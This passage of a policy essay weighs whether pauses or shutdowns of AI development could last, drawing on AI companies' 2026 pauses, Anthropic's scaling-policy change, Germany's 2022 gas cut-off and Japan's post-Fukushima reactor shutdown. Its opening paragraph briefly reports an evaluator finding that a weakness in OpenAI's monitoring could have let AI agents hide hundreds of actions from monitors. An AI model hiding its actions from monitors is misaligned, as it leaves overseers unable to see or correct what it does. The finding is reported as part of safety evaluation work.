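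Those criteria set the April effort apart from OpenAI's September pause, which was to last until the company was "confident" in its safeguards, a judgement only OpenAI could make. Outsiders could still check some of its work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

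The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two full stops lasted two weeks and at most 11 days, and Anthropic's delay was for at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

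On those figures, a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week stop if its rival kept up the same pace. A year-long stop would use up even the longest lead over China that Amodei considers usual. The estimate is rough, since smaller projects continue during a delay and a follower may slow down when it has nobody to copy. But it shows why a company might accept several short pauses and refuse a long one. None of the pauses that had ended by December lasted long enough to test whether a company would give up its lead.

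### Anthropic's policy change in February

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

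The case for such a condition is that a pause by one company may not prevent the danger. If a careful company pauses while a careless one is close behind, the careless one builds the same model a few months later with weaker safeguards. The careful company has then lost revenue and influence, and the public is no safer. A company with a long lead can use the time to make its model safer and still release it first.

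The exemption applies just when a pause is most needed, because companies in a close race have the strongest motive to cut corners and none of them has a significant lead. If they all adopted the same rule, none would have to stop, even if they all thought the next model dangerous. A promise to pause whenever competitors also paused would address the same fear of being overtaken, while still allowing the joint stop that both sides prefer in a trust dilemma. But each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and OpenAI's late announcement of its October restart suggests how hard that would be at present.

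The publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which proved premature. Anthropic delayed its next model even though the new policy gave it a reason to press on, since by Amodei's own estimate it probably had no significant lead in November. The policy is therefore an imperfect guide to what the company will do, but it may better indicate how Anthropic would justify ending a pause that had begun to weaken its competitive position.

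### The argument over slowing everyone down

Both companies have asked for limits that would bind their competitors too. In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", meaning a way for the whole industry to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that AI laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate a slowdown. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

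He went further in his November essay, proposing federal legislation because he thought only a law could make every company comply. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and each release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

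These proposals are what we would expect from companies in a trust dilemma. But a company loses nothing by supporting a law that Congress may never pass, and strict testing rules might be easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to meet than for smaller competitors. The companies' own pauses are better evidence that they mean it, because the pauses delayed their work.

In November Amodei called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One reason he gave was China's kind of government: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. So even the executive who has argued most publicly for slowing down accepts the main competitive argument against a long halt. His proposals would slow American companies by an amount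 he thinks their lead allows.

President Trump rejected even that. After OpenAI's September pause, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* implies that a long lead should make a joint stop easier to accept. But even a state that is far ahead needs some fear of catastrophe to accept one, and Trump considers fears about AI overblown. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore more about the danger than about China, so a longer American lead wouldn't settle it.

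Trump made that remark within days of a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at which he had agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Such contacts could help the two governments deal with an accident, or give them a channel for negotiating inspections later. They do not commit either country to slowing down, and Trump's comments suggest he saw no conflict between warning China about the dangers and trying to stay ahead of it.

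## Germany without Russian gas, 2022: estimating the output lost with an input

Germany lost an input that much of its economy used when Russia cut off natural gas supplies in the summer of 2022, whereas none of the AI companies' pauses took a working tool away from a whole economy. Gas supplied about 27% of Germany's energy, and more than half of that gas had come from Russia. Economists had published an estimate of the damage in advance, so we can compare their forecast with the outcome. We can't tell from this case whether a country would maintain a voluntary shutdown, because Russia made the decision and explosions later wrecked the main pipeline.

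### The dispute in spring 2022

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists published an estimate that Germany would lose between 0.5% and 3% of GDP over the first year if it stopped importing Russian energy (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022, *What if?*). They called this loss "substantial but manageable" and compared it with the 4.5% fall in GDP in 2020, during the pandemic.

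Business leaders expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Michael Hüther, who runs a research institute financed by industry, warned of up to three million more unemployed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

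Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, looked back at the dispute and collected the rival forecasts. Studies commissioned by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of between 6% and 12.7% of GDP. The German central bank predicted 5.1%, and three International Monetary Fund studies predicted 3% or less. Moll and Schularick had helped to write the March estimate, so they were judging their own forecast.

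Pessimists feared a chain reaction in which less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine, and finally harm to hospitals. The government found this persuasive and kept buying Russian gas. In May Jörg Kukies, a senior official in Scholz's office, said nobody could ever determine whether a sudden stop would reduce GDP by 2% or 10%. Moll and colleagues think the highest estimates influenced policy by widening the range, which let politicians dismiss all the estimates as guesswork and listen to company bosses instead.

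Executives described the danger more calmly to their investors. Tarek Hassan, an economist whose comment was published with Moll and colleagues' review, searched transcripts of listed companies' calls with investors. Even at the height of the crisis, gas supply made up only about 2% of the risks German companies mentioned, compared with 7.7% for inflation. Four weeks after his newspaper interview, Brudermüller told investors that BASF was raising its prices and preparing substitutes for gas. His managers said they could halve their gas use without stopping production.

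A government under pressure to end an AI shutdown could make the same comparison between what companies say in public and what they say on investor calls. Companies that had invested heavily in AI would have strong reason to predict ruin in public, but much less reason to frighten their own shareholders. The comparison would miss small firms, which don't hold investor calls and may have fewer alternatives to AI.

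### How the economists made their estimate

Bachmann and colleagues first estimated how much gas Germany would lack. Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only 5 percentage points of that within a year, leaving a gap of 50%. Power stations could burn coal instead, which would free almost 20% of Germany's gas for other users. Homes, offices and factories would therefore have to manage with about 30% less.

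They then ran this shortage through two models. One traces trade among 30 industries in 40 countries, so it can follow a shortage of gas into glass, bottles and medicine. It predicted a loss of just 0.2% to 0.3%. The economists didn't want to lean on such a reassuring result and turned to a much simpler formula, which treats the country as one large factory:

Y/Y₀ = [(1 − a) + a(E/E₀)^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

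Y/Y₀ and E/E₀ are output and the scarce input, each as a fraction of its former level. The term a is the input's share of total spending before the shortage, about 1% for gas. The term s measures how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. At s = 0 they can't replace it at all, and higher values mean easier replacement. The formula assumes that the quantities of all other inputs, including labour and machinery, stay the same.

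For gas, a 30% cut means E/E₀ is 0.7. Bachmann and colleagues set s at 0.1, below the short-run values of 0.15 to 0.25 that most studies of energy demand had found. With s at 0.1, r is −9 and the formula gives a 2.3% fall in output. They rounded this up to 3% to allow for effects that the formula leaves out. The table shows how the estimated loss changes with s.

| Ease of substitution (s) | Output lost if gas falls by 20% | Output lost if gas falls by 30% |
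|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With no substitution, output falls by the same percentage as the gas supply, because every product needs a fixed amount of gas. Industry held roughly this view. Even a little substitution makes the loss much smaller, because gas is a small part of total spending. But in the 30% column, halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 2.3% to 11.3%, which is close to the most pessimistic forecasts. Nobody in March 2022 could have measured s for a shortage of this size precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

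The economists had reasons to think that s was well above zero. A glassworks may be unable to run its furnace on anything but gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad. Substitution is therefore easier across a whole economy than within one factory, and it becomes easier with time. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of earlier research that put the average response of gas demand to price at 0.18 within a year and 0.68 after that.

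### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia reduced the flow through its main gas pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and halted it on 31 August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than in the same months of 2019 to 2021. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the saving in 2022 to mild temperatures.

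German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, but fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures rule out the highest forecasts of the loss. If the cut-off had reduced output by 12%, the economy would have been on course to grow by about 12% without it, which nobody believes. We can't determine from these figures whether the true loss was nearer 0.5% or 3%, because we don't know how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas.

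German production of chemicals, metals, paper and other energy-intensive goods fell by nearly 20%, while output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. The losses did not spread down supply chains, partly because firms imported what German plants had stopped making. BASF, for example, cut its production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas to make, and imported some from its own plants in the United States.

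Two assumptions behind the March estimate were wrong, with opposite effects on the size of the shortage. Power stations saved hardly any gas, because French nuclear plants were under repair and a drought had reduced hydroelectric power. But extra imports came to about 33% of Germany's previous consumption, far more than the 5% the economists had assumed. Germany therefore faced a smaller shortage than they had modelled, so the mild outcome is weaker support for their formula than it first appears.

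The government also spent heavily to limit the harm. It gave each household a credit on its gas bill equal to 80% of its past use multiplied by the gap between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Moll and colleagues give the example of a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and paid €500 when gas cost 5 cents. At 25 cents, the same gas would cost €2,500. The credit would cost taxpayers €1,040, about twice the household's old gas bill.

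Because the credit depended on past use, a household that turned down its heating still saved the full 25 cents on every unit of gas it didn't use. A price cap would have weakened that incentive. A government that had shut AI down could compensate firms similarly, based on their past spending on it. Firms would be paid whether or not they found another way of working, so the payments would give them no reason to delay. This should reduce the pressure to restart, though the cost would grow with AI's share of the economy.

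German households' gas use fell below its usual level for the weather in March 2022, when most customers were still paying the old prices. James Hamilton, an economist who also commented on the review, suspects that people felt a civic duty to use less after seeing tanks roll into Ukrainian villages. An AI shutdown that followed a visible disaster might draw on a similar sense of duty, but a precautionary shutdown would have no comparable images to prompt it.

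### What the estimate left out

Hamilton agreed that the March forecast had been largely correct, but he objected to the formula. It holds labour and machinery constant, but workers and machines stand idle in a recession, so in his view it rules out a recession by assumption. After earlier oil shocks, Americans bought fewer cars, and the factories and workers that made them could not quickly switch to something else. Moll and colleagues accept that leaving out such falls in spending was probably the biggest gap in their work. Two later models that included them put the cost of the same gas shortage at up to 3% and 3.4% of GDP.

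An AI shutdown could cause a larger fall in spending. Investment in data centres would stop, leaving builders and chipmakers with equipment and skills that are hard to use elsewhere. Falling share prices would make people feel poorer and spend less. Bachmann and colleagues had hoped that governments and central banks could offset such a fall, but Hamilton points out that inflation was too high in 2022 for more stimulus. A government planning a shutdown could at least choose a time when it had money to spend.

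He also thought the outcome was mild mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. Before the war, Germany had re-exported much of the gas it imported. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it cut its exports too, so net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Neighbouring countries also used less gas, which left more for Germany. Georg Zachmann, who co-wrote the review, said Germany would have suffered greatly on its own.

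If one country shut down its AI, its firms could likewise buy from abroad the software or designs they used to produce with AI. This would reduce the loss, but the work and income would go to countries that had kept their systems on. A worldwide shutdown would protect best against holdouts, but it would also leave each economy with the fewest substitutes, because there would be no country left to import from.

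Other economists at the discussion doubted that gas was a typical input. Benjamin Harris asked why a shortage of computer chips had hurt car and electronics production so much more. Rebecca Freeman suggested that gas buyers could change suppliers unusually easily, and that sectors with more complex supply networks might not cope as well. AI could resemble either case, depending on whether a firm uses it for a task that stands alone or has built many other tasks around it.

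Germany probably could have stopped buying Russian gas in April 2022, months before Russia cut it off. Moll and colleagues calculate that its gas stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter, instead of the actual 65%. The government did not dare to try. Once Russia cut off the gas, firms had to adapt whether or not they believed they could.

Bachmann and colleagues warned in March that companies expecting a rescue might delay their preparations and gamble that there would be no embargo. Firms that expected a government to end its AI shutdown early might likewise put off adapting, so their losses would stay high and they would keep demanding a restart. A fixed minimum length might lower the cost of a shutdown if firms believed the government would stick to it.

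### Putting AI into the formula

Germany kept about 80% of its gas supply, whereas a full shutdown would reduce the supply of AI to zero. If people can replace AI fairly well, meaning that s is above 1, the formula becomes

Y/Y₀ = (1 − a)^(s/(s − 1))

The next table uses assumed values to show how the two quantities interact. AI's share means its share of total spending, which can be far smaller than the share of firms that use it.

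| Ease of substitution (s) | Output lost if AI's share is 1% | Output lost if its share is 5% | Output lost if its share is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6% | 26% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 14% | 66% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 36% |

At s = 2, an economy with a 5% AI share would lose about 10% of its output, more than twice Germany's loss in 2020. With a 30% share, it would lose about half.

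If s is 1 or less, removing AI entirely reduces output to zero, however small AI's share was. That can't be right for the economy in 2026, because output was nearly as high a few years earlier, without chatbots or coding agents. It would be closer to the truth for a single service that nobody remembers how to run by hand. Whether people can still do the work therefore matters more than AI's current share. The estimates for gas, which are far below 1, can't settle this because they measure how people respond to having less of something rather than none.

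The same formula suggests that exemptions could be very valuable. If s is 0.5 and AI's share is 5%, keeping half of the AI running would limit the loss to about 5% of output. Keeping a tenth would mean a loss of 31%, and keeping a hundredth a loss of 83%. A sensible government would do better than this by saving the exemptions for the work that people were least able to take over. But inspectors would have to watch each exempt system, and every industry would try to prove that it deserved an exemption.

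The formula also leaves out what AI has already produced. Software that AI wrote last year would go on running after a shutdown, as would a factory that AI had helped to design. Losses might therefore be small at first and increase as the software needed repairs. Meanwhile, people would relearn old tasks, which would reduce the losses. We can't tell in advance which would happen faster.

### Does stopping become more expensive as AI grows?

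Opponents of an AI pause argue that its cost will rise until it becomes prohibitive. At present a country could halt AI and still grow through other technologies. But simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make economies grow about ten times as fast. Most inventions and improvements in living standards would then come from AI, so stopping it would stop almost all progress. On this view, pausing AI now is like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was a minor industry but much of the next century's progress depended on it.

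The table supports the first part of the argument. At s = 2, raising AI's share from 5% to 30% increases the loss from 10% of output to 51%. Substitution may also become harder as firms redesign their work around AI and people lose their old skills. If an economy moved from a 1% share with s = 5 to a 30% share with s = 1.2, the loss from a shutdown would rise from about 1% of output to 88%.

However, the 51% loss is measured against an economy that AI has already enlarged. In the formula, removing AI returns output to what people and their other tools could produce alone. With a 30% share and s = 2, AI has roughly doubled output, so losing it would leave people about as well off as before AI, provided that they still had the skills, buildings and older machines of that time. If AI can replace human labour, as the growth argument assumes, people can presumably take back much of the work, though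 more slowly.

That would be little comfort to someone who had taken out a mortgage based on the higher income. Governments would also have made promises about pensions and health care based on that income. The pressure to restart would depend on what people had grown used to, and comparing their standard of living with their parents' would console hardly anyone.

A development halt would reduce output much less at first. Suppose an economy would grow by 20% a year if AI kept improving and by 2% if AI stopped improving. Its output would be 15% lower after a one-year halt than it would have been without one, and 39% lower after three years, though the economy would still be growing. The gap might be smaller, because firms would keep finding new uses for existing models, for instance in robots. It would be larger if the halt worked by restricting the supply of chips, which robot makers also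 need.

If the cost does rise with AI's share, a society that expects to need a shutdown should prefer an early one. Bachmann and colleagues also favored acting early on gas, but because a spring embargo would leave the whole summer to prepare for winter. The argument from growth is therefore a stronger objection to stopping late than to stopping at all. It would justify never stopping only if the danger from AI were small compared with the output at stake, and the formula does not account for that danger.

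## Japan's reactors after Fukushima: a long shutdown and a slow restart

Japan's nuclear shutdown was largely its own choice, whereas Germany lost its gas because Russia cut it off. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and about 160,000 people fled. Japan then had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity, and most of them were undamaged. Fourteen months later none was running, and by late 2026 only 15 had restarted.

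### From 54 reactors to none, and back to 15

The government ordered urgent shutdowns where the risk of earthquakes was high, according to *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023). Most other reactors shut down one by one as they reached their scheduled stops for inspection and refuelling, which a reactor needs every year or so (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Japan restarts first nuclear reactor under new safety rules*, 2015). The last, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012 (Reuters, 2021), leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years.

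The first full shutdown lasted two months, until two reactors at Ohi in western Japan restarted in July 2012 as summer demand for air conditioning grew. They stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years, until Sendai 1, in the far south, restarted on 11 August 2015.

The rest followed slowly. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2024* (2024) lists two restarts in 2015, three in 2016, four in 2018, one in 2021, two in 2023 and two in 2024. The fifteenth reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, restarted on 21 January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline. It is part of the world's largest nuclear plant, whose owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reported that an alarm stopped the reactor shortly after the restart and another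 interrupted its output in March, delaying commercial operation until 16 April.

Fewer than 15 reactors run at any one time, because they still stop for inspections. Genkai 3, for example, was off from 30 June to 27 October 2026, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*. Of the original 54 reactors, 33 could still operate. In the year to March 2026, these produced about a third of their maximum output, the highest figure since the disaster, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis*. The other 21 have closed for good, which lends some support to the fear that an AI pause could become permanent.

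### Replacing the electricity

Power companies restarted old coal, oil and gas plants and imported more fuel for them. In four years the share of Japan's electricity that came from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites a government estimate that replacing nuclear power cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. Electricity from gas is interchangeable with electricity from a reactor, so substitution, which economists had to estimate for German industry, was straightforward in Japan as long as the country could pay for the fuel.

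The table uses Neidell and colleagues' figures for five of Japan's ten electricity regions. The fuel columns show the change in each fuel's share of the region's electricity between 2010 and 2014, in percentage points. The last column shows how much household electricity prices rose between January 2011 and December 2014.

| Region | Nuclear share in 2010 | Coal | Oil | Gas | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
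| Hokkaido | 44% | +20 | +20 | +1 | 33% |
| Kansai (around Osaka) | 44% | +3 | +12 | +26 | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | +7 | −3 | +23 | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | −3 | −4 | +6 | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | −12 | −8 | +18 | 14% |

Okinawa had no reactors, but its electricity prices still rose by 14%, partly because oil was expensive in those years. If prices elsewhere would also have risen by 14% without the shutdown, then the shutdown added 15 to 24 percentage points in Hokkaido, Kansai and Tokyo. This estimate is rough because Okinawa used a different mix of fuels.

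Households felt the increase late because companies needed the government's permission to raise prices and had to show that they had cut their own costs first. Officials also worried about public anger. Changing the regulated part of the price took about two years, according to He and Tanaka. Until then, the companies absorbed much of the loss, which gave them a strong reason to want to restart their reactors, while most customers had little to complain about.

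The government also asked people to use less electricity. It set voluntary targets for cuts in each region, as high as 15% around Tokyo in the summer of 2011, and suggested that households use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. In a survey of the Tokyo area, 71% of respondents said they had raised the temperature setting. Across Tokyo and the north-east, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C. By He and Tanaka's calculation, higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, so most of it came from appeals and social pressure.

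Carbon emissions rose because fossil fuels replaced most of the nuclear power. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) estimates that restarting one reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, could cut liquefied natural gas imports by about 1.3 million tonnes a year. Burning that much gas releases roughly 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Replacing a reactor's output with coal would have released more.

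### Deaths from using less electricity

Most Japanese homes rely on electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling, so people who cut back on electricity may get dangerously cold. Neidell and colleagues tested this with monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. They compared regions where prices jumped at different times and by different amounts, depending on how much nuclear power each region had lost and what replaced it. A 10% rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3% after two months, roughly the time it takes to receive a higher bill and react.

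They then estimated an equation for deaths, which in simplified form is

log M = Σ aᵢTᵢ + b log P + Σ cᵢTᵢ log P + other factors

M is a city's age-adjusted death rate in a given month. Tᵢ is the number of hours in temperature band i during that month and the one before, and P is the price of electricity two months earlier. The key term, cᵢ, measures whether an hour at a given temperature is more deadly when electricity costs more. Neidell and colleagues found a clear effect only below 0°C. An hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C, and a 10% price rise added about another 0.01%.

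This comes to 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities over four years. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if everyone else responded the same way. For comparison, the paper cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded in its abstract that stopping nuclear power had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The 2022 revision keeps this conclusion in the text but not in the abstract. The conclusion depends on scaling up from the cities, because the 1,280 deaths estimated there are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362. It also compares deaths from the shutdown with deaths from an accident that had already happened. To judge whether the shutdown saved lives, we would need to know how many people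 a second accident might have killed and how much less likely the shutdown made one.

He and Tanaka's estimate is much higher. They compared regions with stricter and looser electricity-saving targets and estimated that the campaigns caused about 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning in summer. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. Both results can be right, since one concerns prices and the other the government's appeals. But the regions with the strictest targets had often depended most on nuclear power, so He and Tanaka's estimate may include some other effects of losing it.

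Whichever figure is closer, nobody could say which of the people who died would have lived if the reactors had been running. Their families had no reason to blame the shutdown, so these deaths probably added little to the demand for a restart. Some harm from an AI shutdown could be equally hard to see, such as an illness that a hospital diagnosed later than it would have with AI.

### Who wanted the reactors back

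Power companies were the first to press for restarts. New safety rules took effect on 8 July 2013, and companies applied that day to restart reactors at Ohi, Ikata and Sendai, according to records of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (2019), an industry body. TEPCO especially needed money because it has to dismantle Fukushima Daiichi and compensate the people it harmed. It spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) on safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa while the plant earned nothing, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*.

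Other industries wanted cheaper and more reliable power. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reported that TEPCO's bills were at least 10% higher than those of the two western companies that had restarted more reactors. The government was also promoting AI and computer chips, which use a lot of electricity, so AI's growth is one of the reasons Japan now gives for ending its nuclear shutdown.

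Japan's national governments mostly favoured restarts, but these came slowly. In 2014 the cabinet called nuclear power an important source of steady electricity but promised to reduce the country's dependence on it. In 2018 it set a target of 20% to 22% of the country's electricity by 2030. The February 2025 plan dropped the promise to reduce dependence but set a target of 20% by 2040, roughly the same goal ten years later. Reactors supplied 9% of the country's electricity in 2024.

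Local opinion on restarts was mixed. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa employs about 6,700 people, and Hokkaido's power company has promised to cut household bills by 11% if Tomari 3 restarts. But people who live near a plant would be the first to flee an accident, and the South China Morning Post described local governments as reluctant in 2024.

Voters took more than a decade to change their minds about restarting reactors. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has asked about restarts every year since 2013. In each poll before 2023, about 30% of respondents supported them and 50% to 60% were opposed. In February 2023 supporters led by 51% to 42%, and a year later by 50% to 35%. The business newspaper Nikkei found a majority earlier, in March 2022, with 53% in favour and 38% against (reported in The Japan Times, 2022). The previous September, 44% had been in favour. Nikkei asked about restarting reactors "if safety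 can be ensured", and that condition probably won over some people who would have told Asahi they were opposed.

The shift came as energy prices surged around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* names energy costs as a factor in the 2023 result, and Tokyo also received warnings of electricity shortages in March 2022. But prices had already risen by about a third in some regions between 2011 and 2014 without producing a majority for restarts. By 2022, eleven years had passed since the accident, and the risk of shortages may have mattered more than higher prices. An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post also credited the argument that nuclear power helps against climate change.

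Once opinion had turned, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government moved quickly, proposing in 2022 to speed up restarts, extend the working lives of old reactors and build new ones to replace those that close. The Asahi Shimbun editorial *Without national debate, radical nuclear policy shift intolerable* (2022) complained that the government had spent only four months on the policy and made no serious effort to win broad support. In May 2023 parliament passed a law that lets reactors run for more than 60 years, but the law could not make them restart.

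### Safety rules, local consent and the courts

Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. Its July 2013 rules required better protection against natural disasters and terrorism, and every reactor had to meet them before restarting. The table combines the Forum's records with dates from *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2024* and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

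| Reactor | Applied | Passed the safety review | Restarted | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | September 2014 | August 2015 | 2 years 1 month |
| Ikata 3 | July 2013 | July 2015 | August 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Ohi 3 | July 2013 | May 2017 | March 2018 | 4 years 8 months |
| Onagawa 2 | December 2013 | February 2020 | October 2024 | 10 years 10 months |

The regulator gave priority to reactors with a different design from Fukushima's, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Onagawa 2 shares the Fukushima design, which helps explain its long wait to restart. Even after passing the review and restarting in June 2021, Mihama 3 had to stop that October because its owner had missed the deadline for building a backup facility in case of terrorist attacks.

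A company also needs the agreement of local authorities, including the governor of the prefecture. Governors approved restarts at Onagawa in November 2020, Shimane in June 2022, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in November 2025 and Tomari a month later. Onagawa then took almost four more years to restart, so the governor's consent was not always the slowest step. TEPCO caused some of the delay at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa itself. Someone had misused an employee's identity card to enter the plant's control room, and equipment for detecting intruders had been faulty for months. In April 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there until it had fixed the problems.

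Residents who objected could go to court. In March 2016 a court in Shiga prefecture shut down Takahama 3, in a neighbouring prefecture, less than two months after it restarted. Ikata 3 also stayed off under an injunction until the Hiroshima High Court lifted it in September 2018. In December 2020 a court in Osaka revoked the permits of two Ohi reactors, but the government appealed and one of the reactors restarted the following month. Tomari 3 has passed its main safety review and has the governor's approval, but a court ruled against the plant in 2022. A higher court is due to decide in January 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan holds drills for an accident at the Tomari nuclear power plant*.

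These obstacles remained even in 2026, when the pressure to restart was unusually strong. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, described a global oil crisis and a prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pushing for more reactors. Yet Japan Today reported in May that no further restart was planned for the year to March 2027, because no remaining plant had both the regulator's approval and local consent. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa may have to stop within years if its operator can't find space for the used fuel.

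The long wait also gave companies a motive to cheat. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified data on how well its Hamaoka plant would withstand earthquakes. *La carte et la situation des centrales nucléaires japonaises en 2026* (2026) reports that the company later tried to hide evidence from the regulator. In September its president resigned and it withdrew its applications to restart two reactors. An AI company losing money in a shutdown would have the same motive to cheat when testing its own models, so a regulator would need to run the tests itself or have an independent party run them.

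Some of the delay was practical. CNA reported that half the people working at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had never worked at an operating plant. An AI company would also lose experienced staff during a long shutdown, but it would have less to rebuild. Its model files wouldn't deteriorate, and it could return an older model to service soon after the data centre had power.

### Germany's extension of 2022–23

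Germany faced the opposite decision, whether to keep reactors running past their closing date. After Fukushima it had passed a law to close all its reactors by the end of 2022. Three were left when Russian gas stopped, and they supplied about 6% of the country's electricity. The Free Democrats in the governing coalition wanted them to run longer, while the Greens opposed buying new fuel. Chancellor Scholz let all three run until 15 April 2023. Parliament changed the law to permit the extension but allowed no new fuel, and the reactors closed on the new date.

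A price shock delayed the closure by three and a half months but did not reverse it. By April gas was far cheaper than at its peak the previous August, and the lack of new reactor fuel made a second extension difficult. A government under pressure to end an AI shutdown could try something similar, by letting a few systems run until a fixed date. The German case is only mildly encouraging, because the reactors produced so little of the country's power that nobody had to ask whether the economy could manage without them.

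### Which of these conditions AI would share

Japan could wait to restart its reactors because other countries sold it fuel. Selling gas earned money for Australia, Malaysia, Russia and the United States, but it did not give any of them a decisive lead over Japan. If Japan shut down its AI and bought AI services abroad, it would be paying the companies it might later have to catch up with. In a worldwide shutdown, it would have nobody to buy from.

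Ending an AI shutdown would not automatically require approval from many parties. When the United States suspended Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department could end the suspension alone, and did so in less than three weeks. A government that wanted a longer shutdown could create obstacles like Japan's by law. It could set new safety standards, require an independent regulator to approve each model separately, and let people who might be harmed challenge an approval in court. Courts could also shorten a shutdown, because AI companies would probably sue to turn their systems back on, whereas in Japan residents sued to keep reactors off.

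The most useful part of Japan's arrangement may have been that a deadlock left the reactors off. They shut down for routine maintenance and could not restart until the regulator and the governor agreed. Disagreement would likewise prolong an AI shutdown if companies' licences expired unless the government renewed them, but it would end the shutdown if the order itself had to be renewed every few months.

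Even so, Japan's shutdown began with an accident that everyone had seen, and for a decade most people in Asahi's polls opposed restarts or were undecided. A government that switched AI off as a precaution might set up the same legal barriers, but voters might want them removed. An AI shutdown would also be easier to evade than Japan's, because a company could copy its model onto a server in another country.

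## Covid restrictions: how long people accepted lost output

In spring 2020, governments across much of the world closed shops, schools and workplaces to slow the spread of Covid-19. The closures are the largest recent case of whole populations giving up output to avoid a danger. Much of what people lost had no substitute, whereas Japan could replace its nuclear power with other fuels.

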